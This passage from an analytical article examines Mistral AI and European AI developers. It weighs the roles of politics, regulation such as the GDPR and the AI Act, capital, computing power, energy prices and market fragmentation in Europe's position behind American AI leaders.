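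Dastin writes that the decision made technological independence a more urgent issue in Europe. The agreement with Microsoft came a month later and the €3 billion round less than three months later. Both deals reflect what investors and Microsoft expect customers to do, and both were probably under discussion before June. The proper test would be to compare Mistral's new contracts before and after the order, but the company has not published them.

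The timing suggests that politics, more than the laws, caused the extra demand. But politics explains only a limited part of it if only a quarter of Mistral's business depends on sovereignty. The GDPR may have helped indirectly, because it had already made companies list their suppliers and examine American surveillance law. Companies with that paperwork could react to the events of 2025 and 2026 much faster than those starting from nothing.

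### Why European developers trail the leaders

Mensch argued against the rules. Mistral has a compliance team of five, which he called tiresome but affordable for a company of its size. But he said a founder who wants to start now will see the pile of laws, notice that Europe celebrated the AI Act in 2024, and want to leave for the United States. Some investors have concluded that Europe has lost because it regulates too much. On this view, the main harm is that some companies never start in Europe, which can't be seen in Mistral's accounts. The studies that found fewer apps and fewer venture deals after the GDPR support his argument.

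He added that Americans promote this story and that Europeans have come to believe it. The public calls to pause the AI Act, including the one he signed, surely spread it further.

The rules cost Mistral very little compared with computing. Five employees at €120,000 a year cost €600,000, or 0.06% of its research budget. The €5 million assumed earlier for a developer's entire fixed compliance cost would buy about half a megawatt of computing for a year at Mensch's prices, and Mistral's site near Paris has 44 megawatts.

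European developers have far less **capital and computing power** than their American competitors. According to the playbook, Europe's share of global venture capital is 5%, against 52% for the United States. Cornelißen mentions reports that Anthropic signed computing contracts worth up to $517 billion within eleven months, about 150 times what Mistral raised in its record round. Not all of that money will be spent, but even a much smaller sum would far exceed Mistral's round. *Qu'est-il advenu de la startup française Mistral AI ?*, an article on the French developer site Developpez.com, likewise attributes Mistral's loss of ground to a lack of computing power and funding.

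Energy prices matter less than the debate suggests. Mensch said that electricity makes up about 10% of the cost of producing tokens, so a host paying twice as much for power would have costs about 10% higher. That increase matches the regional surcharge and is a real handicap for a host that competes on price, but it doesn't explain why the best models are American. France has an average electricity surplus of about nine gigawatts, which Mensch counts as an advantage. He fears that American companies will buy it up within two years because they can pay before the demand exists. European companies lack the capital to do the same.

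Fragmentation is partly a market problem and partly a regulatory one. Europe has about sixty telecoms operators and the United States three, according to Mensch, so an American start-up can win one customer with a budget twenty times larger. Mistral had to open legal entities in about ten European countries, each with its own labour law, taxes and rules on share options, and Mensch signed hundreds of documents to do it. He called this lack of a single market the main burden of European regulation. European founders who complain about rules may therefore mostly mean national company and tax law, which weakening the GDPR or delaying the AI Act would not change.

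Fragmentation also protects Mistral a little. Mensch said European customers are more open to long partnerships, which American suppliers find hard to copy. Once Mistral has spent a year adapting a model to a manufacturer's machines, a slightly better American model is not enough to make the manufacturer switch.

A rough comparison with other countries suggests that money, computing power and a large home market decide which developers lead. Canada and Japan lie outside the AI Act and have no equally strict law on AI, yet neither has a developer that matches OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. China requires developers to register their public chatbots and controls what the models may say, and it has produced the strongest open-weight models. The comparison is weaker evidence about smaller developers, since a start-up with €2 million in revenue and a €200,000 legal bill may fail because of the rules.
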